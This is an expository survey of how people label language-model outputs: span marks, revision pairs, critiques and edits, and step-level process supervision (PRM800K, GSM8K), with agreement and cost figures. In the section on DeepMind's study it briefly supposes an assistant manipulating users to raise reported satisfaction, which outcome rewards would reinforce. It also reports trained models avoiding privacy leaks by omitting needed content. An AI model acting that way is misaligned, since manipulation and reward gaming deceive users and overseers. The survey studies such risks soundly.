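When annotators choose between, rate or rank responses, they judge each response as a whole. If they reject a 600-word answer because of one false sentence, the label also counts against the rest of the answer. Span feedback is more precise because annotators mark specific stretches of text as good or bad, often with a reason.

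Suppose a model answers the question about eggs in pancakes like this: "Use a quarter of a cup of mashed banana for each egg. Bananas contain no sugar, so add plenty of syrup." An annotator highlights the second sentence and ticks "factually wrong". A language model, given the question, the answer and the mark, then changes the sentence to "Bananas are sweet, so you may want less syrup." The team stores the two versions, which differ only in that sentence, as a preference pair with the revision preferred. The annotator could also have written a comment for the model to act on, or fixed the sentence by hand, as some of Anthropic's annotators did in 2022.

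Nobody has compared the original response with its revision, as someone would have for an ordinary preference pair. The label is correct only if the revision is an improvement, and the rewriting model may have introduced a new mistake or ignored the mark.

### A separate reward for each kind of error

Span labels can also train reward models without any rewriting. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, calling the method Fine-Grained RLHF. They used T5-large, a small language model, to answer ambiguous factual questions from supplied passages. Annotators highlighted text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, then checked the remaining text for claims that were wrong or that the passages did not support. Missing information has no text to highlight, so annotators recorded it for the whole response and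 marked the passage sentences that the response should have used.

Two annotators marked the same 300 responses. They rarely drew exactly the same boundaries, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error. The researchers therefore extended each factual mark to the whole sentence. For relevance, they split sentences at commas and semicolons to get smaller units.

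"Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training" uses a separate reward model for each kind of error and gives each a weight: 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. A sentence with no commas counts as one segment for relevance, so if it is relevant but false, it gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 as soon as it ends. If it is relevant and true, it gets 0.8. A conventional reward model gives a single score after the last word, which doesn't show which sentences raised or lowered it.

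A side experiment on toxic text used an automatic scorer instead of annotators to compare two ways of rewarding a language model. One version based the reward on the toxicity of the whole text, and the other based it on the change in toxicity after each sentence. The most toxic of four outputs per prompt averaged 0.130 with whole-text rewards and 0.081 with sentence rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both versions used the same scorer, so the gain came from scoring each sentence as the model wrote it.

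The results with human labels were less clear. On 200 test questions, the model trained with span feedback made fewer errors of both highlighted kinds than one trained on preference pairs. Its answers were also more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%. When annotators compared overall quality, though, they preferred its answers in 30.5% of cases (61) and the other model's in 24.5% (49), with ties in the rest. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide more than a quarter of the time.

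Wu and colleagues report that annotators took about six minutes per question either to mark the errors in one response or to compare all six pairs among four responses. Writing an answer took about 15 minutes. The equal annotation times make span feedback look slightly more efficient than it is, since it covered only one response per question.

The three rewards also conflicted. Without the relevance reward, responses grew by about three quarters because the model copied large parts of the passages. Without the factual reward, it gave short answers and made more things up. Choosing how to weight the rewards therefore requires a judgement about what a good response looks like as a whole.

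*Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (2024) applied the idea to single tokens, the words or word fragments a model produces one at a time. It used minimal edits to a response to identify which tokens to reward, and reported a win rate up to 5.1% better than the baseline's with the same amount of data.

### Rewriting a response one mark at a time

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, turned marks into preference pairs instead. Annotators read two long responses to a demanding question about a document, such as a restaurant review or a research paper. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked their reasons on a list, which had 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one. The researchers had built the list from a pilot in which people explained their marks in their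 own words. The annotators then chose the better response.

Annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per response, and gave an average of 3.8 reasons for each mark. The marked passages averaged about 80 words, so annotators often highlighted whole paragraphs.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had written the responses, then revised them. Given all of one annotator's feedback, it fixed one disliked passage at a time, from left to right, and wrote out the full response after each fix. A response with three disliked passages therefore became a chain of four versions, and each version formed a preference pair with the next. A software check discarded chains in which a single step changed several places.

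Annotators took 455 seconds per pair of responses to do the full task, compared with 419 seconds to only choose between them. The full task yielded an average of 10.4 possible training pairs, one from the annotator's choice and 4.7 from the revision steps for each response.

- Marking: 3,600 / 455 × 10.4 ≈ 82 pairs per hour
- Plain choice: 3,600 / 419 × 1 ≈ 9 pairs per hour

This makes marking look nine times as productive, but the extra pairs add much less than that because they all come from the same two responses and share most of their text, like the overlapping pairs from a ranking. CH-Wang and colleagues caution against simply counting pairs, and their training results support this. They trained the 8B model on different selections from the data and had people compare the resulting models.

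| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, automatic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 1383 | 1355 |
| Plain choices between two responses | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original response and its first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original response and its final version | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Neighbouring versions, random sample | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Neighbouring versions, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

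Elo is a rating system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side will beat the other:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

The model trained on all the revision steps scored 1634, 169 points above the one trained on plain choices (1465), so it should win about 73% of comparisons between the two. Almost all of the gain came from using revisions at all, because using nearly five times as many revision pairs added only 14 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 52% and could easily be chance.

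The human ratings are imprecise because they come from only 263 comparisons over 40 prompts. The 95% interval for the 169-point gap runs from 4 to 247 points, which corresponds to win rates of 51% to 81%. The automatic judge's 2,898 comparisons give a gap of between 207 and 291 points. Revised pairs are probably better training data than plain choices in this setting, but the setting is narrow, with 277 annotated responses and a small model.

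It is also unclear how much the human marks contributed. The language model made a second attempt at responses for the revised pairs but not for the plain choices, so some of the gain may have come from the rewriting alone. CH-Wang and colleagues have not yet tried letting the model criticise and revise its own responses without human marks.

The small difference in time is also surprising. Annotators marked about ten passages and ticked about 40 reasons in only 36 extra seconds, so marking must have replaced some of their usual reading and thinking. The researchers' explanation is that annotators already go through these reasons silently when they choose. That seems plausible for two long answers to a hard question. For short answers, which people can compare in a few seconds, marking would probably add much more than 9% to the time.

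Teams that adopt this format may also have to change how they train. CH-Wang and colleagues found that training with DPO on pairs of neighbouring versions could badly damage the model. If two responses share nearly all their words, DPO can lower the probability of both and still widen the gap between them. The revision results in the table come from a different loss, which suits pairs that differ only slightly.

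### Do annotators mark the same things?

On 100 items that all four annotators judged, they agreed moderately on which response was better (Fleiss' kappa of 0.47), but their agreement on the exact passages and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that these results are consistent, because annotators weren't asked to mark everything. One person might mark a false claim and another a dull introduction, and each might accept the other's point.

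Much of the disagreement between annotators over which parts to mark probably doesn't come from carelessness, but this removes the usual way of catching careless work. If two careful annotators mark mostly different parts of a response, a third annotator's low overlap with them is weak evidence of carelessness. A team could instead show one annotator's marks to another and ask which are fair. It could also fix the units in advance, for example by splitting the response into separate claims, as the DxHF interface does.

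*PrivacyAlign* uses fixed questions instead. Its 599 annotators labeled 1,350 pairs of messages that an AI agent might send on a user's behalf. They all answered the same yes/no questions about leaks and omissions, so agreement is easy to measure. Cohen's kappa was 0.606 for the choice of the better message, 0.558 for leaks and 0.120 for omissions.

Raw agreement on omissions was 75.8%, nearly as high as the 78.4% for leaks. The paper attributes the low kappa mostly to rarity, because annotators marked only 16.5% of messages as omitting something and much of their agreement could be chance. That is true, but omission labels are also less dependable than leak labels. The published rates imply that when one annotator reported a leak, a second also did about 81% of the time, compared with about 27% for omissions.

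A likely reason is that the screen showed annotators only the scenario, the user's instruction and the two messages, not the long record of emails, documents and stored memories from which the agent had worked. They could therefore notice a missing fact mainly when the other message contained it. Annotators need the source material to label missing facts, and those in Fine-Grained RLHF had the source passages in front of them.

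### When designers redraw the screen

Wu, Swearngin and colleagues at Apple compared four kinds of feedback in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (2025). They asked 21 professional designers to judge app and web screens that a language model had produced as code. Each designer spent 10.5 minutes on each of the four annotation interfaces, in random order.

Annotators ranked by picking the better of two screens, commented by typing a list of criticisms, and sketched by drawing boxes or points on the screen and attaching a comment to each. To revise, they improved the design themselves in drawing software. When they commented or sketched, a language model changed the code to follow their feedback, and the new screen was labeled as preferred over the old one.

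Six members of the research team then picked one screen from each pair in a sample, without knowing which was supposed to be better.

| Format | Annotations | Agreement with the six judges | Agreements minus disagreements, if they had judged every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 | 49.2% | −17 |
| Commenting | 152 | 57.3% | 22 |
| Sketching | 181 | 63.6% | 49 |
| Revising | 64 | 76.1% | 33 |

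Sketches led to better revisions than comments did, perhaps because they were easier to act on. Designers who sketched wrote things like "make this text larger", and the software gave the model the code under each box. Designers who only typed comments made broader points, such as that a screen had poor information hierarchy, without specifying what to change.

Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on each kind of feedback and used each one to train the language model. The same six people then made 405 blind comparisons between the resulting models and two baselines. The model trained on sketches did best, followed by the one trained on revisions. Training on comments or rankings did not improve on the original model, and the model trained on rankings did worst.

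The last column of the table crudely combines the amount of data with its quality, but it ranks the four formats in the same order as the model comparison. Revisions were the most reliable, and sketches made up for some of their noise by being almost three times as numerous. Still, each pair of models was compared only about 27 times, so each win rate has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way. The same people had also measured agreement, so any taste they shared would affect both results.

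The agreement figures are weaker evidence against ranking than they look, because the two kinds of pairs were very different. The team had generated 32 screens for each description and kept the eight with the highest automatic scores. This removed the obviously bad screens, so designers ranked ones of similar quality. A revised pair consists of a screen and a professional's attempt to improve it, and people with different tastes can agree that the tidied version is better. The 49.2% agreement on rankings therefore measures whether people share a preference between close alternatives, while the 76.1% on revisions measures whether designers made visible improvements.

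Peng and colleagues also had participants rank pairs of generated screens, but without this filter. Any two participants agreed 62.4% of the time, about the same as the 63.6% for sketches. The two studies used different screens and participants, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that much of ranking's poor result came from the choice of pairs. A fairer test would have designers rank the original screens against the revised ones without telling them which was which.

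The judges sometimes preferred the original, even though revised pairs assume the revision is better and the training data recorded every revision that way. They preferred the original about 24% of the time when a professional had revised it, and 43% of the time when a language model had revised it using a designer's comments.

Revising has an advantage that agreement rates don't measure. Suppose a checkout page makes the total price hard to find. One designer might highlight the price in colour and another might move it to an empty area. If they had to rank the two solutions, they might disagree, and the label would be noise. As separate revisions, both teach the model that the original needed fixing. Revisions can also contain designs that the model would rarely produce by itself, whereas a ranking is limited to what the model has already written.

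The reward model trained on 181 sketched screens also improved two other language models from the same Qwen family. The stronger of these, Qwen3-Coder, then beat GPT-5 in the team's comparison.

### Critics, editors and written reasons

Marking and revising need different skills, and one person doesn't have to do both. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gave the two jobs to separate groups. More than 7,000 annotators contributed to this Nvidia dataset, which contains critiques of 81,642 responses and edits of 14,461 of them.

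Critics wrote two to ten sentences about a response, beginning with a fixed phrase to rate its helpfulness on a five-point scale. As in HelpSteer2, the team kept only the three judgements of each response that agreed most closely. The team did not send editors the responses that most critics found perfectly helpful, because there was nothing to fix, or those that most found not helpful, because an editor would have had to start from scratch.

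Early on, many editors ignored the critiques and changed whatever they personally disliked. These bad edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, while good edits added 33. Wang and colleagues suspect that deleting text was easier than writing it. The team could not have identified the bad edits by length alone, because individual edits of both kinds often added or removed hundreds of characters. They had these tasks redone, then paired 3,274 good edits with the bad edits of the same responses.

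The editing form also did not record which criticisms an editor had acted on. The team later had to use a language model to compare each critique with the editor's summary of changes, and dropped the critiques that the summary did not address. A checkbox beside each criticism would have recorded this at the time.

The team used the data to train one model that writes critiques and another that edits responses to follow them. At first, the editing model returned about 30% of responses unchanged, probably because human edits keep most of the original words, so copying a response comes close to imitating them. The team stopped this by training the editing model further with a reward model that had learned to prefer good edits to both bad edits and unchanged copies.

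*HelpSteer3* also includes the kind of control that CH-Wang and colleagues lacked, a second editing model that never saw critiques. On the difficult prompts of Arena Hard, unedited responses scored 85.0, those edited without critiques 84.5, and those edited with critiques 86.4. On the easier prompts of AlpacaEval, editing without critiques did better, scoring 67.4 against 64.4 with critiques and 57.6 for unedited responses. Critiques may therefore help on hard tasks, where an editor needs to know what is wrong, but the difference on Arena Hard is small and the scores have margins of about 1.5 points. The critiques in this test also came from a model trained on human critiques.

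Human ratings gave only weak evidence that the full system helped. It generated several responses, critiques and edits for each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. People judged its answers better than single responses from the original model on 16 prompts, worse on seven and about the same on 21.

Written reasons can also help without any editing. The explanations in HelpSteer2 did little to improve its reward models, which had to learn general lessons from free-form comments. *PrivacyAlign* instead gave the comments to a language model as guidance when it judged new responses to the same prompt. This judge saw two earlier responses with everything people had written about them. For comparison, the researchers trained a conventional reward model on the choices and leak labels. They then trained three small models with the judge and with the reward model, and measured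 how often these produced clean messages, which neither leaked private information nor omitted anything necessary.

| Model | Clean messages before training | With the trained reward model | With the judge that read the annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

The judge did better every time, but the written reasons may not fully explain why. The omission labels were too sparse to use in training the reward model, whereas the judge had access to them. Models trained with the reward model learned to avoid leaks by saying less, and omitted something necessary in about 60% of their messages. The models that graded the results were also given the human annotations, which could favour the method that used them in training. That method works only for prompts that people have already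 annotated.

### Where whole-response judgement is still better

Some faults don't belong to any particular passage. A reply to someone who has just lost a job can be cold throughout without a sentence that anyone would highlight. CH-Wang and colleagues' list of reasons includes an unsuitable tone, a one-sided answer and a misunderstood question, and annotators had to attach each to a stretch of text. This may partly explain why the marks were so long.

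Coherence is difficult for a similar reason. If a model rewrites the second paragraph in a plain style and leaves the other four unchanged, that paragraph may improve while the response as a whole gets worse. CH-Wang and colleagues say that the versions in the middle of a chain may be less consistent than the original, although training treats each version as better than the last. A correction can also contradict something further down, which only a person who reads the whole revised response will notice.

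Judging the whole response is also quicker when the response is too flawed to fix. If an answer rests on a misreading of the question, the annotator can reject it with one click instead of marking every sentence. Nvidia's team did not send unhelpful responses to its editors, for much the same reason.

For long responses with faults that people can point to, it makes sense to collect both marks on specific parts and an overall choice. The annotator has to read both responses anyway, so asking for an overall choice after the marks adds little work. The team can build revisions from the marks and have other people compare a sample of these revisions with the originals, in random order and without labels. Such comparisons take little time, at least for images. The six judges at Apple made 695 comparisons in about three hours of combined work, or roughly 16 seconds each, while a designer needed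 almost three and a half minutes to revise one screen.

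## How do people label reasoning step by step, and what does it gain?

Annotators who highlight passages in prose rarely mark the same ones, partly because each decides where a passage starts and ends. A worked solution to a maths problem is already divided into lines, and a line such as "15% of 240 is 34" is wrong regardless of the annotator's taste. Most research on process supervision has therefore used mathematics.

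### Marking the first mistake in school maths

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) made an early comparison of process and outcome supervision in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and a solution written by a language model, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right answer.

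In first-error labelling, annotators work through a solution's steps in order and stop at the first wrong one. In one form of this method, researchers labelled every earlier step "correct" and labelled the wrong step and everything after it "incorrect", so one judgement labelled a whole solution.

Only 21 of 91 candidates passed the entry test, which required them to find the first mistake in at least three of four solutions. The team later discarded the work of four of the 21 because those four agreed with other annotators less than 75% of the time. This left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels, or about six per solution.

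The remaining annotators picked the same first wrong step 92% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.915. The figure is slightly inflated because the team had used the same problems to decide which annotators to drop. Agreement was much worse when annotators looked for mistakes in solutions with a correct final answer. They agreed 87% of the time on whether the whole solution was sound, but kappa was only 0.34. If the annotators were about equally strict, each found fault with roughly 11% of the solutions, and a second annotator agreed with only about 40% of those judgments.

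For example, one of these solutions is about a boat that takes on two litres of water for every ten feet rowed. The model wrote that this was 0.2 litres for every ten feet instead of every foot, but it then multiplied 0.2 by 80 feet and got the correct answer of 16 litres. An annotator marked the line with the wrong unit as a mistake, but another could reasonably have accepted it as a slip of wording. In another solution, an annotator marked a blank line as the mistake, though the researchers would have called the solution correct.

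Uesato and colleagues at first also asked annotators to correct the wrong step, but later stopped. Some corrections put the result of a calculation before the calculation, which is hard for a language model to imitate. Others changed the solution to follow the reference solution when the model had been using a different, valid method. The team also had no easy way to measure agreement between two written corrections.

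### What each kind of feedback achieved

The researchers trained some models only on whether the final answer was right. These models wrote many solutions and learned from those that reached the correct number. The researchers trained others on GSM8K's human-written solutions, which is also a kind of process supervision because the model imitates every step. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers selected one by majority vote or by a vote that gave more weight to solutions with high reward-model scores.

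The team trained the outcome reward model (ORM) on final answers and the process reward model (PRM) on annotators' step labels. In some versions, they also used a reward model's scores to train the language model further. The last column shows how often annotators found a reasoning mistake when the final answer was correct.

| Training of the language model | Selection | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
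|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

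Outcome supervision produced right answers nearly as often as process supervision. But models trained directly on final answers made far more reasoning mistakes that checking the answer would miss.

However, the step labels added little. With the same language model, selecting solutions with the PRM instead of the ORM reduced reasoning error from 4.4% to 3.5%. The ORM figure ranges from 0.6% to 8.3% and the PRM figure from 0.5% to 6.5%, depending on whether one annotator or both had to report a mistake, so the improvement is not clear. Most of the benefit of process supervision in the table came from the human-written solutions.

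The ORM had apparently learned to check steps without step labels. Its predictions matched the annotators' step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a wrong step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. A wrong step in school maths also usually leads to a wrong answer, so the two kinds of label rarely conflict. The researchers warn that this may not hold in other domains. For example, an assistant could raise its users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them, and outcome supervision would then reward the manipulation.

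### How OpenAI collected PRM800K

OpenAI repeated the comparison in 2023 with about 80 times as many step labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) used MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than GSM8K. The researchers first trained a version of GPT-4 to write one step per line, so that software could reliably split each solution into steps. The resulting dataset is PRM800K.

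Annotators saw the problem, its correct final answer and the model's solution, and labelled each step positive, negative or neutral. The team withheld the reference solution to avoid biasing annotators towards one method, as had happened with DeepMind's written corrections. They showed the final answer because it could help annotators notice when they had misunderstood a problem.

In phase 1, annotators built each solution together with the model. The model proposed several versions of the next step, the annotator labelled all of them, and the solution continued from an acceptable one. If every version was negative, the annotator could write a step. This was slow and often tedious because the alternatives tended to repeat one another. Some solutions went through long runs of reasonable steps that made hardly any progress, and others kept going wrong and needed constant correction. Phase 1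 produced only about 5% of the final dataset.

In phase 2, the model wrote whole solutions in advance. Annotators read each one from the top and stopped at the first negative step, so they didn't have to read the rest of a failed solution. Having whole solutions also let the team check the final answers first and choose which solutions were worth labeling.

One record in the released data shows the procedure. The problem is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, and the model's solution has 15 steps. The annotator labelled the first two steps neutral because they only restated the task and proposed factoring both numbers. The annotator labelled the third negative because it factorised 200,000 incorrectly, labelled four alternative versions of that step, and then stopped without labelling the remaining 12 steps. The task took 4 minutes and 38 seconds. If that were typical,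 the 75,000 solutions in the training set would have taken about 5,800 hours to label.

OpenAI could check annotators against gold answers, which Anthropic's team could not do with preferences. Before phase 2, every annotator labelled 30 problems for which researchers had already marked the steps that could reasonably count as wrong. Only those who matched these labels at least 75% of the time could continue. OpenAI also hid 10 to 20 such problems in each later round, removed annotators whose accuracy fell too far, and used common mistakes to write further training material.

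The team collected 1,085,590 step labels. They then dropped about a quarter of them, which came from quality checks or from tasks that annotators had been unable to complete, leaving about 800,000. Anyone budgeting for a similar project should expect to lose a substantial share of labels for the same reasons.

### What neutral and negative mean

*Let's Verify Step by Step* defines a neutral step in two ways. In the main text, neutral steps are ambiguous, such as a step that is subtly misleading or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. In the annotators' instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to check but makes no progress. The instructions call the buttons "Great" (positive), "Okay" (neutral) and "Bad" (negative).

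The instructions are a better guide to the data than the main-text definition, because annotators worked from them. Annotators also had a separate "Unsure" option for cases the instructions didn't cover, so they had little reason to label a step neutral when in doubt. A team that copied the main-text definition would get different labels, because its annotators might call a suspicious step neutral and continue, while OpenAI's would call it negative and stop.

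How much a step advances a solution is a matter of degree. Suppose a problem asks for the last digit of 2^10000, and a model works out 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on, one power per line. The early lines deserve a positive label because they reveal a repeating pattern, but at some point further powers stop helping. OpenAI's instructions allowed annotators to switch to neutral anywhere between 2^6 and 2^10, so two careful annotators could label several lines in a row differently.

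Annotators were told to label a true step negative if they needed pencil and paper to check it, because the model hadn't explained it well enough. Gibberish, irrelevant remarks and obvious dead ends also counted as negative. But a sensible idea that failed later could still be positive, because OpenAI wanted the model to learn to recover from failed attempts. The PRM therefore learned which steps annotators would accept, which depended mostly on correctness but also on clarity and good judgement.

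These rules also covered missing work, which has no line of its own to label. In one example from the instructions, the problem is to solve x² + x = 0. A model factors this as x(x + 1) = 0, writes that if x is not 0 then x + 1 = 0, and answers x = −1. Every line before the answer is true. Annotators were to label the answer negative because the model never checked the case x = 0.

### A solution with its first error at step 5

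Suppose a model takes 12 steps to work out what each pupil pays for a school trip. Steps 1, 3 and 4 are correct and useful, while step 2 only restates the question. Step 5 calculates 15% of 240 as 34 instead of 36, and step 6 correctly subtracts 34 from 240. Step 8 correctly calculates a bus fare unrelated to the discount, and step 10 contains a separate mistake.

Under the phase 2 rules, an annotator gives this solution five labels: positive, neutral, positive, positive, negative. Steps 6 to 12 get none. The PRM is a language model that predicts a label at the end of each step, and training raises the probability it assigns to the annotator's label. From this solution, it learns that the first four steps were acceptable and that step 5 was not, given the steps before each. Because the later steps have no labels, it learns nothing about the correct bus fare or the mistake at step 10.

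Lightman and colleagues accepted this loss partly to make the comparison with outcome supervision fairer. For a correct solution, both kinds of supervision indicate that every step is right. For a wrong solution, both indicate that there is a mistake, and process supervision adds only the location of the first one. Both also take a similar amount of human work when nobody knows the final answer in advance, because an annotator has to look for mistakes anyway to decide whether a solution is right.

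Other projects continue past the first error. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had experts label every step of solutions to olympiad problems, and counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake or built on one. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), which tests models on altered versions of familiar puzzles, has a separate label for a "cascading error", where a step starts from an earlier step's faulty conclusion. The same solution therefore gets quite different labels:

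| Project | Step 2 (restates the question) | Step 5 (first mistake) | Step 6 (builds on it) | Step 8 (true, unrelated) | Step 10 (new mistake) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| PRM800K, phase 2 | Neutral | Negative | No label | No label | No label |
| Pandit and colleagues | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect |
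| *PHANTOM RECALL* | No error | Error | Cascading error | No error | Error |

DeepMind's method labels step 8 incorrect, even though the step itself is true, because the label records whether all the steps so far are correct and an earlier one is not. If a team mixed these labels with ones that judge each step separately, it would teach the reward model that a true statement about a bus fare is false. *PHANTOM RECALL* reports that pairs of annotators agreed about 91% of the time, so people can apply the finer labels consistently, though this figure is not corrected for chance.

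First-error labelling works poorly for models that correct their own mistakes. Suppose step 7 had instead been "Wait, 15% of 240 is 36", and the rest of the solution had followed correctly from there. Phase 2 annotators would have stopped before seeing the correction, and DeepMind's method would have labelled it incorrect. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) develops PRMs for this kind of reflective reasoning. Its step labels come from language models, and people check both the verdict and the reason given for it.

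The choice also affects how a team sets up its software. Potato's first-error mode follows DeepMind's rule and switches off the neutral label, so it can't reproduce PRM800K's phase 2. The closest match is the mode for judging steps separately, with the neutral option on and annotators told to leave everything after the first negative step unmarked. The team can then exclude the unmarked steps from training.

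### From step scores to one score

To choose between whole solutions, the PRM has to combine its step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that the steps were correct. Taking the lowest probability is a simple alternative. For a solution whose four steps have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30:

- Product: 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.30 ≈ 0.25
- Minimum: 0.30

Both rules give this solution a low score because of its last step. They differ more on long solutions with many small doubts. If each of 12 steps has a probability of 0.89, the product is also about 0.25, but the minimum is 0.89. The product therefore penalizes longer solutions, even when no single step looks bad.

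Multiplying step scores suits first-error labels. Every labelled step in phase 2 comes after steps that the annotator accepted, so the PRM learns the probability that a step is right given that the earlier ones were. The product of these probabilities is the chance that the whole solution is right. Multiplying would be a mistake with DeepMind's labels, because the score at the last step already estimates whether everything so far is correct. Multiplying it by the earlier scores would count the same possible errors more than once.

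Scoring a solution also requires deciding whether neutral steps count as correct. Lightman and colleagues counted them as correct, which fits the definition in the instructions. They had kept the neutral label partly to put off this choice until after collection. The choice made little difference, as all four combinations of scoring rule and neutral treatment gave results within one percentage point of each other.

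### What PRM800K gained

The researchers tested each reward model with best-of-N selection, using up to 1,860 solutions for each of 500 MATH problems kept out of training. They also tested the models, with 100 solutions per question, on recent Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American students take for college credit, and on recent AMC10 and AMC12 mathematics competitions. These newer questions were less likely to have appeared in the model's training data.

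| Test | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC10 and AMC12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All newer exams | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

On MATH, the PRM solved 29 more problems than the ORM, and its lead grew with the number of solutions per problem. The exam results are in some ways more impressive. The PRM beat a simple vote on every exam, while the ORM did worse than the vote on all three AP exams and beat it overall only because of the AMC questions.

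These percentages measure how often the final answer was correct, so some of the chosen solutions may contain bad reasoning. Unlike DeepMind, OpenAI didn't have people check for this.

The PRM and ORM were also trained on different datasets. The PRM was trained on 75,000 solutions, most of them wrong and chosen because they were hard to judge. The ORM was trained on 100 random solutions per problem, a set more than ten times as large that shared no solutions with the PRM's. Training the ORM on PRM800K alone would have put it at a disadvantage because so many of those solutions had wrong answers. The team tried adding PRM800K solutions to random ones, but the ORM did not improve. The large-scale results therefore show that OpenAI's best PRM beat its best ORM, but not how much of the gap was due to step labels.

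Lightman and colleagues trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions, with between 1 and 200 solutions per problem. Human labels for all of them would have cost too much, so the large PRM labelled them instead. One group of small models was trained on its step labels, a second on only its overall label for each solution, and a third on only whether the final answer was right.

Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. Overall verdicts came second, ahead of final-answer checks, because the large PRM that produced them could reject solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. The same PRM produced the step labels, so their advantage over overall verdicts must have another cause, probably that step labels show where the mistake is.

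### Choosing convincing wrong solutions

Showing annotators random solutions wastes much of their time, because many contain obvious mistakes that the PRM can already spot. In phase 2, OpenAI instead looked for solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high PRM score. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in such a solution (unless the answer checker was wrong), so an annotator's labels were likely to correct that error. The team retrained the PRM several times during collection and used the latest version to choose the next solutions.

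Lightman and colleagues used small models to measure the benefit of choosing mostly convincing wrong solutions to label, again with the large PRM in place of people. A small selector model scored 1,000 solutions per problem by how convincing they were. In each training set, 80% of the solutions were the most convincing ones with wrong answers, and 20% were the most convincing of the rest, whether right or wrong. The researchers compared how fast performance rose with the number of labelled solutions, and estimated that random selection would need about 2.6 times as many to reach the same performance.

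The saving in human time could be smaller than 2.6 suggests, because that figure is based on the number of solutions, and a person probably needs longer to find a subtle mistake than an obvious one. People may also miss more of the subtle mistakes, while a PRM takes the same time over every solution and is not affected by fatigue. The largest training set also did slightly worse than the trend predicted, perhaps because choosing 200 of 1,000 solutions left less room to be selective. When the researchers retrained the selector between rounds, as they had during the real collection, the process became unstable and brought no further gain.

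### Why DeepMind found a smaller difference

Uesato and colleagues found that a process reward model (PRM) and an outcome reward model (ORM) chose right answers almost equally often, while Lightman and colleagues found that the PRM did clearly better. To explain the difference, Lightman and colleagues point to their stronger base model, larger amount of human feedback and harder problems.

The amount of feedback probably mattered a lot. DeepMind trained its ORM on 96 solutions to each of about 7,100 problems, or roughly 680,000 solutions. It had only 1,560 labelled solutions for its PRM, so it started from the finished ORM and adjusted it gently. The resulting PRM could hardly have differed much from the ORM. OpenAI had 48 times as many labelled solutions for its PRM.

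Models can also learn more from step labels on harder problems. DeepMind's ORM could learn to check steps from final-answer labels because a wrong step in a GSM8K problem usually leads to a wrong answer. Lightman and colleagues say that solutions with right answers and wrong reasoning are a particular problem in MATH, and final-answer labels mark these solutions as correct. They therefore consider the large PRM's overall verdicts a fairer baseline than answer checks for domains where such solutions are rarer.

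Neither project shows that step labels are a better way to train the language model itself. OpenAI used its PRM only to select solutions. DeepMind trained with both kinds of reward model and got nearly the same final-answer error, 12.9% with the PRM and 12.7% with the ORM. Pandit and colleagues, reviewing later research, report that PRMs used as rewards in training have brought only limited improvement over outcome rewards. They credit most recent progress in openly published reasoning models to training on problems whose answers software can check.

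### Labelling steps in harder problems

Language models now solve most school and competition problems, so annotators have to find mistakes in much harder work. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions across many subjects. In a pilot, six annotators labelled 18 solutions. Pairs agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% on whether the solution contained a mistake, but only 43% on exactly where the first mistake was. Allowing a difference of one step raised the last figure to 64%.

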